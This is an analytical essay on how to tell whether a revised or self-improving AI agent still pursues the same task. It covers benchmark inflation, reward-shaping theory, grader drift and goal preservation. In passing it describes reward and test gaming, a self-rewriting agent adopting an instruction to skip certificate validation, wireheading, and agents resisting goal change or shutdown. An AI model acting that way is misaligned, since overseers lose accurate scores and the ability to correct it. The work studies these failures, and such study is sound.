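# Deciding whether a modified agent is still solving the same task

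## What can change between two versions of an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running programs or searching the web, and looking at each result before acting again, until it stops. Most agents today consist of a large language model and the software around it. Developers revise both parts often, and some agents now revise parts of themselves. To decide whether a new version is better than the old one, people usually run both on a set of test problems and compare the scores. That comparison assumes that both versions attempted the same task and that success meant the same thing for both. There are several accounts of what counts as "the same" here, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about a single upgrade.

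### One score, four explanations

Suppose developers give a bug-repair agent 100 software bug reports, each with the relevant code, and run a suite of automated tests on every repair it submits. Sixty repairs pass. The developers then modify the agent and run the evaluation again, and 80 pass.

The agent may have become better at repairing bugs, in which case it would also do better on bug reports it has never seen. Or the bugs may have become easier. An agent that repairs 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones scores 60 on a set of 40 easy and 60 hard bugs (36 plus 24). The same agent scores 80 on a set of 80 easy and 20 hard ones (72 plus 8). A looser test suite could also raise the score. If 20 of the 40 rejected repairs failed only because they broke some other feature of the program, deleting the checks on other features raises the score to 80 without any change in the repairs. Finally,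 the answers may have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. If the developers retrained the agent on data that happened to include the published fixes for 20 of the bugs it had missed, the new version can reproduce those fixes without being any better at finding fixes itself. These explanations can also combine, with ten of the 20 added points coming from real skill and ten from a looser test suite.

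A "task" here includes a goal, the range of situations in which the agent pursues it, the means it may use, and what counts as success. The grader is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another language model or a person. The metric is the number computed from the grader's verdicts, in this case the count of passing repairs. The true objective is what the people who set the task want, presumably software that works for its users and that the next programmer can maintain. The metric only approximates this objective. As Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, passing tests cover selected behaviour, and a repair that passes may still be poor or insecure code.

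Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the score of an agent version $A_t$ as an expected verdict:

$$m_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ \tau \sim A_t(x)}\,[\Phi(x,\tau)]$$

Here $x$ is a problem drawn from the pool $D$, $\tau$ is the record of what the agent does with it, and $\Phi$ is the grader. A change in any of $A_t$, $D$ or $\Phi$ can raise $m_t$. Leaked answers change the agent, but they help it only on the problems that leaked. This is one reason Ren and colleagues want the pool held out, with no overlap between the test problems and the material used to improve the agent.

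The task and the metric can change separately. If the developers let the new version send questions to the engineer who wrote the faulty code, the task changes, because the agent may now use expert help to repair code. The bugs, the tests and the way of counting repairs stay the same. If the developers instead keep the task the same but count a bug as repaired when either of two attempts passes, only the metric changes. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would score 84% on average by that count.

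Published definitions differ on which changes to an agent also change its task. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance at a class of tasks $T$, as measured by $P$, improves with experience. $T$ and $P$ are separate terms, and the definition makes sense only if both stay fixed as experience grows. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as an environment together with a goal, and its definition of the environment includes the feedback function and the actions open to the agent. Taken literally, this means that changing the grader changes the task, and perhaps adding a tool does too. This is a very strict reading, but it isn't obvious which part of it to give up.

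### Weights, harness and the improvement procedure

When an agent repairs a bug, it changes the program, but the agent itself changes only if it keeps something from the experience that affects its later work. Zhou and colleagues build their survey on this distinction. An agent can keep what it learns at several levels of its design.

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompts, memory, tools and controlling code around the model are its harness (Ren and colleagues say "scaffold"). Retraining the weights is slow and expensive, and it affects everything the agent does. Harness edits are quicker and easier to inspect and undo, but they can change more than they appear to. A new tool adds actions the old version lacked, and a new memory system changes the information available to the agent at each step. Ren and colleagues therefore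 argue that harness edits change the decision process in which the agent operates, while retraining improves how the agent acts within a fixed process.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its model frozen but can revise eight kinds of component while it works: tools, written methods, sub-agents, workflows, connectors to outside services, environments, memory and plugins. An "environment" here is the interface through which the agent observes and acts, so two versions may differ in what they can see of the same problem. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software repairs, the system resolved 79.07% of the problems with revision switched off and 82.08% with it on. It archives the exact content of each component version and rejects different content under an old version number. Without a rule like this, a test result may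 refer to a component that no longer exists.

The deepest changes are to the procedure that produces changes. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting repairs it has not tested. In one variant, the agent adds an instruction to its prompt to run the tests before submitting. In another, it revises the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. In the recursive variant, it rewrites the method for revising such rules, replacing a single adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Existing systems differ in similar ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) places the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of modified coding agents, among systems that rewrite themselves but may rely on a fixed way of generating and evaluating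 the rewrites. In Hyperagents, the agent that does the rewriting can also be revised.

Pu and colleagues stipulate that the objective, acceptance criteria and budget stay fixed throughout their coding example, but in a real system any of these may change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish four kinds of change: a correction to the current answer, a lasting change to the agent, a change to the part that proposes improvements, and a "criterion change", which alters the evaluator or the definition of success. One system can make several of these changes at once. Duan et al. (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, conclude that a report on such a system must record which component changed and which evaluation stayed fixed.

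### The self-improvement loop

Most systems that improve themselves run the same loop. The system examines its failures, proposes a change, and evaluates the resulting candidate version, often on a set of development problems. A procedure called a gate then determines whether the candidate replaces the current version, and the loop starts again from whichever version is kept. Pu and colleagues give the example of SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code, prompts and tools. On 50 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, its score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 edits.

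A gate that checks only the total number of repairs can miss regressions, which are bugs that the old version repaired and the new one does not. The 80 repairs of the new bug-fixing agent might include 52 of the original 60 and 28 new ones, in which case there would be eight regressions. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of regressions on previously solved problems alongside the average.

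The gate also determines which changes accumulate. In self-improvement, "better" always means better according to some evaluator, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) stress in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Harmful changes can therefore accumulate too. In an experiment recounted by Pu and colleagues, Roesner and Kohno ran Hyperagents on benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates. In response, the rewriting agent added a standing instruction not to check whether a website's certificate is valid. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

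A gate can also accept a change that scored higher only by chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze a loop that scores its starting version and 99 proposals, none of them any better, and accepts each proposal that beats the current score. If the scoring errors are independent, the loop accepts about four proposals on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, the reported score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations, all of it spurious. For an agent with a 60% chance of fixing each of 100 bugs, one standard deviation is about 5 points, so luck could raise the reported score from 60 to roughly 72. Luck would not plausibly raise it to 80, but could account for more than half of a gain from 60 to 80. The remedy is a further test on problems that played no part in the selection. Of the 90 studies in their census that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% report such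 a test.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no procedure that always reaches a decision can guarantee, for arbitrary programs, both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. Both guarantees are possible when evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is finite, which is how people run self-improvement loops in practice.

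### Open and silent changes of standard

All this assumes that the standard stays fixed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng observe that when a loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and they can rise solely because the criterion changed.

Developers sometimes change the standard openly. Those working on the bug-fixing agent might decide that repairs must also pass a security scan. They record the decision, the reason for it and who made it, then rerun the old version under the new rule. If the old version now scores 52, that is the figure to compare with the new version's result. Pu and colleagues describe this kind of rescoring and add that the revised criteria also need validation. They also hold that a higher score does not justify relaxing a safety or fairness requirement, and that such changes need authorisation.

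Openly changing an agent's objective may well be the right thing to do. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that is honest and stable but keeps optimising an objective no longer worth pursuing. A bug-fixing agent could become very good at repairing a program that its users have abandoned, and the problem would not show up in any of its scores.

A silent redefinition of success happens when what the metric rewards changes without anyone deciding on or recording the change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which nobody intended to loosen the standard, but the model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden check stayed flat.

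People's standards also change, and sometimes they rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines human votes on language models that had not changed. Individual voters became harsher over time, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The paper proposes that people judge each system against what they have come to expect from the whole category, so an unchanged system gets lower ratings as its rivals improve. A developer who treated the votes as a direct measure of quality would have concluded that an unchanged model was getting worse. Rising expectations could also hide a real improvement.

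### Five views and two questions

A silent change of standard plainly spoils the comparison between 60 and 80. It is much less clear what has to stay the same for the comparison to be sound. There are five main views:

- A task is a ranking of possible behaviour, and two versions have the same task if the same conduct counts as better or worse for both, whatever numbers express the ranking.
- The agent's present goal is the yardstick, so a version should judge each proposed change by the goal it has now and not by the one it would have afterwards.
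- A fixed outside test settles the matter, provided that neither the agent nor its improvement loop can alter the test.
- Scores must measure the same ability in every version, so that equally able versions can expect equal scores, which an unchanged test may fail to ensure.
- The standard itself may change, as long as the change meets certain conditions, such as authorisation and a way of relating old scores to new ones.

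An unchanged test may no longer set the same task for a changed agent. If a bug-fixing agent gains a web browser, for example, the same 100 bug reports may call for a good search where they used to call for diagnosis. The situations an agent meets in use can also change, which statisticians call dataset shift. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formally assumes that users' tasks follow the same distribution for every version of the agent. That is a reasonable starting point for a theory, but it takes for granted much of what is in dispute.

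Gains on the measure also may not add up to gains on the task. Arpit Bhayani, a software engineer, compares agents that rewrite their own prompts to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank. Each edit looks fine beside the previous version, but after enough edits nobody can tell whether the agent still does its original job. Twenty accepted edits that each add one point would raise the bug-fixing agent's score from 60 to 80, but its users might not get twenty more working repairs.

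## The view that the task is a ranking of possible behaviour

Developers who retrain an agent often change its numerical rewards. They might give five points for each repaired bug instead of one, or add a bonus for diagnosing the bug before trying to fix it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from such rewards, has an exact account of which changes matter. On this account, two versions of an agent have the same task if their rewards rank all possible behaviour in the same order, from best to worst, even if the numbers differ.

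### States, policies and returns

The theory describes a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. It also includes probabilities for where each action leads, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which gives the number the agent receives when action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

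A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and each trajectory has a return:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One policy ranks above another if its expected return is higher.

Suppose a bug report can be unread, diagnosed or closed. On an unread report, the agent can diagnose the bug for a reward of −1, or guess at a repair, which gives a reward of 2 and closes the report. On a diagnosed report, it can repair the bug for a reward of 10 or give up for a reward of 0, and either action closes the report. With $\gamma = 0.9$, diagnosing and then repairing returns $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. Guessing returns 2, and diagnosing and then giving up returns −1.

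### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number obviously keeps this order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policies stay the best. In the example, let the potential be 1 for an unread report, 5 for a diagnosed one and 0 for a closed one. Diagnosing now earns $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 1 = 2.5$, guessing earns 1, repairing earns 5 and giving up costs 5. It looks like a different scheme, since a step that used to cost something now pays. But every return has fallen by exactly 1:

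| Policy | Original return | With shaping | With only a 3.5 bonus for diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose, then repair | 8 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Guess | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Diagnose, then give up | −1 | −2 | 2.5 |

This is because the added terms cancel along the trajectory. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later, when discounting has reduced the loss to $\gamma\Phi(s')$. Only the term for leaving the starting state, $-\Phi(s_0)$, remains, and no policy can affect it. The last column of the table omits the loss on leaving each state, and there giving up after a diagnosis ranks above guessing instead of below it.

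Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may make an inferior policy the best one, unless one assumes more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, illustrates this with a simulated bicycle that loses 1 for each step and gains 100 at the goal. If every step in the right direction earns an extra 3, the agent does better by riding in circles, because a step forward and a step back together gain 1. In a more complicated version of the problem, Randløv and Alstrøm's learning agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road also add 3 for each step forward, but they subtract 3 for each step back, so the agent no longer gains by circling.

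Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates include the potentials. Shaping of this kind therefore gives the learner a head start. This result is the best argument for the ranking view, because it separates help with learning from a change of task.

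However, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved that potential-based shaping is certain to preserve the whole ranking if and only if the policies share a distribution of starting states. In the example, an agent that starts on a diagnosed report and repairs it originally earns 10, while one that diagnoses and repairs an unread report earns 8. After shaping, they earn 5 and 7. Developers who test one version on raw reports and another on already diagnosed reports could therefore reverse their conclusion by adding a bonus that looks harmless.

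*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses Skalse and Abate's theorem that, in a given environment, two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and a redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action that leaves its expected reward unchanged. Suppose a test suite passes a certain repair half the time. Replacing a reward of 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure with a reward of 5 either way leaves the expected reward for that repair unchanged. If someone then fixes the suite so that the repair always passes, the original reward gives 10 and the replacement gives 5. So even on this view, whether two rewards set the same task depends on the environment.

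### Agreement on the best behaviour is not enough

Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank imperfect policies differently, so comparing only their best policies is a simpler but inadequate test of whether they set the same task. Suppose three actions earn 10, 5 and 0 under one reward and 10, 0 and 5 under another. A perfect agent takes the first action in both cases. An agent version that takes the first action 70% of the time and the second otherwise averages 8.5 under the first reward and 7 under the second. A newer version that takes the first action 75% of the time and the third otherwise averages 7.5 under the first reward and 8.75 under the second. The newer version is therefore worse under the first reward but better under the second.

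Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, add that the best option may become unavailable. An agent that has learned A > C > B when its users want A > B > C behaves perfectly until A is unavailable, and then it picks C, the outcome they like least. Training an agent on a reward and watching what it does can't reveal this error while A remains available.

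The ranking also has to cover policies as well as individual results. For example, one agent might have a 60% chance of repairing each of 100 bugs, while another always repairs the same 62 and never the other 38. With one attempt per bug, the first agent repairs 60 on average, so the second ranks higher. If a bug counts as repaired when either of two independent attempts passes, the first agent's average rises to 84 and the second agent stays at 62. The order of the two agents reverses, though everybody still agrees that a repaired bug is better than an unrepaired one. On the ranking view, this change of metric has changed the task that the metric sets.

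### Rankings that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a task is from how a designer communicates it to a learner. Rewards are one way to communicate a task. The paper considers three definitions of the task itself. It can be a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. It can be a partial order over policies, so the designer can mark some as excellent, some as passable and some as forbidden, and leave the rest unranked. Or it can be a partial order over trajectories, which allows instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that reach the halfway point within twenty".

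Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Similarly, in bug repair, suppose a project accepts either of two error-handling styles as long as the agent uses the same one in every file, and the state records only the current file. A Markov reward that makes both consistent policies optimal must make either style optimal in each file, so mixing the styles is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, in general, each such reward permits certain actions in each state, and the optimal policies are exactly those that use only permitted actions. No such reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

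These cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Adding the agent's earlier choices to the state would solve the problem of error-handling styles, but rewards over whole histories become much harder to learn as the histories grow.

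I think this clarifies the ranking view more than it refutes it, because the view is about the order, and a reward function is only one way to write an order down. It does mean that two versions of an agent could share a task that neither version's rewards fully capture.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Requiring the rankings to match exactly is a strict standard, because reversing a single pair of policies makes the task different. Theorists have therefore looked for a distance between reward functions that is zero when the rankings match and grows with the harm a mismatch can do.

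Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by stripping out any shaping, replacing each reward with a standard form:

$$R_{\text{std}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,[m(s') - \bar m]$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are both random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. A potential on either state also changes these averages, so that it cancels, and the term with $\bar m$ removes any constant. The method then draws transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards across them. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the distance because it doesn't affect the correlation.

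The distance limits regret, meaning the return that an agent loses under reward $R_A$ by following the best policy for $R_B$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The constant $K$ is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the best policies make. In a simulated maze, agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, scored −5.47 and −5.57, compared with −5.19 for training on the true reward. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, scored about −27 and −31. The small distances also predicted good scores in a maze with the wall moved.

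Skalse and colleagues found two faults in EPIC. It can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. Its bound also depends on the overall size of the reward, although the gap between the best and worst policies is what matters. If the best policy returns 10.1 and the worst returns 10.0, a loss of 0.1 is the full difference between them.

Their replacement, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes redistribution as well as shaping, then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. One way to remove both is to score each action by how much it gains or loses against a fixed reference policy. In the bug-report example, a reference policy that guesses on unread reports and gives up on diagnosed ones is worth 2 from an unread report and 0 from a diagnosed one. Diagnosing therefore scores $-1 - 2 + 0.9 \times 0 = -3$, repairing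 scores 10, and guessing and giving up each score 0. The shaped rewards produce the same four scores, so the distance is zero. With only the bonus for diagnosing, the −3 becomes 0.5, and the distance is about 0.34 out of a maximum of 2, using Euclidean length for both the size and the distance.

A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, and it gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with actual regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

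Distances estimated from samples are harder to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between two opposite ones. The estimate was correctly smaller for the equivalent pair, but nobody could have told from 0.90 alone that the two rewards defined the same task.

### Comparing graders across versions

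Language models now grade much of other models' work, and a new version of the grader may rank that work differently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared the rankings that two adjacent versions of Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6, produced on a benchmark. The two versions ordered about 5 of 45 pairs differently, which gives a Kendall correlation (agreeing pairs minus disagreeing ones, as a share of all pairs) of 0.78. Some of this difference could be noise, since each version reversed between 3% and 6% of its individual verdicts when the researchers ran it again.

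A grader can also become stricter without obviously changing how it ranks the work. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same research papers and were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. All 19 papers whose verdict changed went from acceptance to rejection, as one would expect if the ranking stayed the same and the bar rose. But a higher bar can change the task for whoever writes the papers. If the bar is 6 out of 10, an author whose papers always score 7 gets more of them accepted than one whose papers alternate between 9 and 3. If the bar is 8, the second author gets more accepted.

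### When nobody has written the reward down

EPIC and STARC compare reward functions, but the users of a bug-fixing agent have never written a reward function for good software. The developers could measure the distance between an old test suite and a new one, but a small distance would show only that the two suites agree. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances particularly for data that include the true rewards.

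Defenders of the view can reply that people can rank behaviour without a formula. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank a sample of behaviour, then use Kendall's correlation to compare that ranking with the one a reward produces. In their example, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs among these four behaviours, so the correlation is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

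In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see this score. The study used only a 4-by-4 grid. Its "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, so it didn't test what happens when the expert is inconsistent. One advantage of asking for rankings rather than ratings is that people who have become stricter overall may still put the same two repairs in the same order.

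### Behaviour that the comparison never sampled

Each of these measures depends on which behaviour it covers. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to exploit this. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random exploration and almost zero on those from an expert, but agents trained on it scored about −30.

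Missing data make EPIC's results vary even without a trap. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) used EPIC to standardise rewards that differed only by shaping, which should have given the same result every time. It did when every transition was sampled, but the standard deviation of the results was 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Large gaps are normal because many conceivable transitions can't happen. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's own measure relies more on transitions that actually occur, and its results varied less. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC needs estimates of a policy's value, which brings back much of the computation that direct comparison was meant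 to avoid.

Defenders of this view respond that the coverage should be chosen better. When Gleave and colleagues mixed expert and random behaviour, the distance to Mirage rose to 0.397. One can also search deliberately for cases where the rewards disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compared reward models on the pairs of answers where they differed most, and found that five such pairs per comparison gave nearly the same ranking of models as 100. Ten random pairs gave much less stable results. Gleave and colleagues also point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including training an agent and watching it, gives information only about the transitions it visits.

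That last reply is fair, but retraining makes the problem worse because it leads agents to behave in ways the old sample didn't include. Agreement on the old behaviour is weaker evidence about a version that behaves differently. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the grader with the highest accuracy on a fixed test does not necessarily train the best agent. In one run, the rating of an agent trained under a specially trained grader peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. An agent trained under an off-the-shelf grader had reached 542 at the same point.

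### New tools

Suppose the bug-fixing agent gains a browser and can now look up a published fix, which closes an unread report in one step. The old reward function doesn't cover this action. One developer might value it at 10, because the bug is gone, and another at 0, because copying doesn't count as repairing. Looking up the fix is then the best policy under the first developer's reward and worse than guessing under the second's. But the two rewards agree about everything the old version could do, so no distance computed over the old behaviour could distinguish them.

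Formal work on growing sets of actions treats new actions as a change to the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) replaces the old decision process with a new one that includes both the old and new actions. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) uses similarities among actions to carry over what an agent has learned. That helps the agent adapt quickly, but we can't use similarity to old actions to decide whether copying should count.

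A defender of this view might define rewards over results instead of actions. If "closed with a working repair" is a state and the reward depends only on reaching it, the old ranking already covers the fix the agent looked up. This works well when people care only about results. If the task also limits which methods the agent may use, the state has to record how the agent got the repair, and someone has to decide how to rank the new states. Redesigning the memory or interface can also change the states, and may remove something the old goal referred to.

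Another option is to list the browser as an action from the start and treat its arrival as a change in what that action does. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend computing the distance with the new environment's transitions when the environment changes. But Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that suits them all. The developers may then have to change the reward to keep the task the same.

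Under the ranking view, when an upgrade adds new tools, the new ranking can be required to agree with the old one wherever both apply. This would reveal a developer who had quietly begun to prefer guessing to diagnosis. Where a looked-up fix belongs in the ranking remains open until the people who set the task decide.

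## The view that the agent should judge changes by its present goal

An agent that has to accept or reject a proposed modification can judge it by the goal it has now. It will then normally reject a modification that would make its successor pursue something else. On this account, the agent's own choices keep the task the same from one version to the next. The ranking view instead compares two versions from outside, and it requires people to rank whatever the new version can do that the old one couldn't.

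### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the initial program acts on the world, for instance by repairing bugs with some existing learning method. The other part searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself. The axioms for these proofs describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function $u$, which expresses the goal as a number. In the standard case, $u$ is the expected total of future rewards.

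The search produces candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves a "target theorem" about one of the candidates:

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and continue searching})$$

The machine then runs the rewrite. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the present code might find later, so the machine won't settle for a small gain if waiting would bring a larger one. The left-hand side includes everything the rewritten program will do, including its own later rewrites. A change that speeds up bug repair today but leads to bad rewrites next month fails if the loss is larger than the gain.

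The utility function is part of the code that the machine may rewrite. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change this function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A machine whose goal is to produce working repairs could therefore switch to the goal of closing bug reports only if it proved that the switch would produce more working repairs.

In this strictest form of the view, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, and proofs about an agent's future success on real software are hard to find. Some loss is unavoidable anyway, given Moser and colleagues' proof that no automatic gate identifies exactly the real improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs. An agent that keeps its goal may also lose abilities. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat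 one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced agents would protect their goals from modification, even if they weren't designed to. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal, and changing that goal is one of the actions available. A successor with a different goal would usually do less for the present one, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. For the same reason, it would guard against corruption of whatever measures how well its goal is being met. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which summarizes the argument, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess.

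The summary also describes exceptions. A system may accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one if it expects to be shut down otherwise, and a very poor system may accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. Similarly, developers might threaten to withdraw a bug-fixing agent unless it also aimed to keep its repairs short. If the agent expects to make 60 working repairs with the mixed goal and none after withdrawal, it should accept the mixed goal, judging by its present one. But the two goals rank some repairs differently, so the agent would be approving a change of task. Its approval is therefore weaker evidence that the task is the same than it first appears.

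### Three ways to value a change

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for certain agents. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a guarantee for this agent also covers less capable ones.

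A *hedonistic* agent scores future events by the utility function it will have when they happen. An *ignorant* agent scores them by its present function, but predicts that its present policy will continue to choose its actions whatever modification it makes. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but predicts the actions that the modified version would really choose. At time $t$, the three value an action as follows:

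$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u_k$ is the agent's utility function at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The label on $\mathbb{E}$ shows whether the prediction ignores (ig) or includes (re) the effect of modifications on later choices.

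For a small example, take an agent with ten bug reports and a utility function that gives 1 for each working repair. An attempted repair works 80% of the time, and the report stays open if it fails. The agent can also close a report without repairing anything, which always works. Before it starts, it may switch to a utility function that gives 1 for each closed report. After the switch it would close all ten reports and repair nothing. Without discounting, the two choices have these values:

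| Agent | Keep the present goal | Switch to counting closed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent switches because the new function will give it a higher score. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to go on repairing bugs after the switch. Only the realistic agent both foresees the empty closures and scores them by its present goal.

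Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives 1 whatever happens. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers that a bug in its text interface lets it make this change. It then has no reason to win games, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its maximum score. They also prove that an ignorant agent has no reason to seek or avoid harmful modifications, so it may damage itself by accident.

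The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function in all the situations that actually arise. Suppose the agent adopted a version that would act worse than the original policy after some possible observation. Keeping the original policy would have been at least as good after every observation and better after that one. Since the model gives every observation a nonzero probability, keeping the original policy would have had a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not have adopted the new version. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

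Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because the realistic value is the expected utility measured by the original function. The theorem adds a clear statement of the conditions, which are that the agent judges changes by its present goal and knows what its modified version would do. Agents that rewrite their own prompts often fail the second condition, as Hyperagents did in adopting the instruction to skip certificate checks. An agent that doesn't know what a change will do could make that mistake without aiming to write insecure code.

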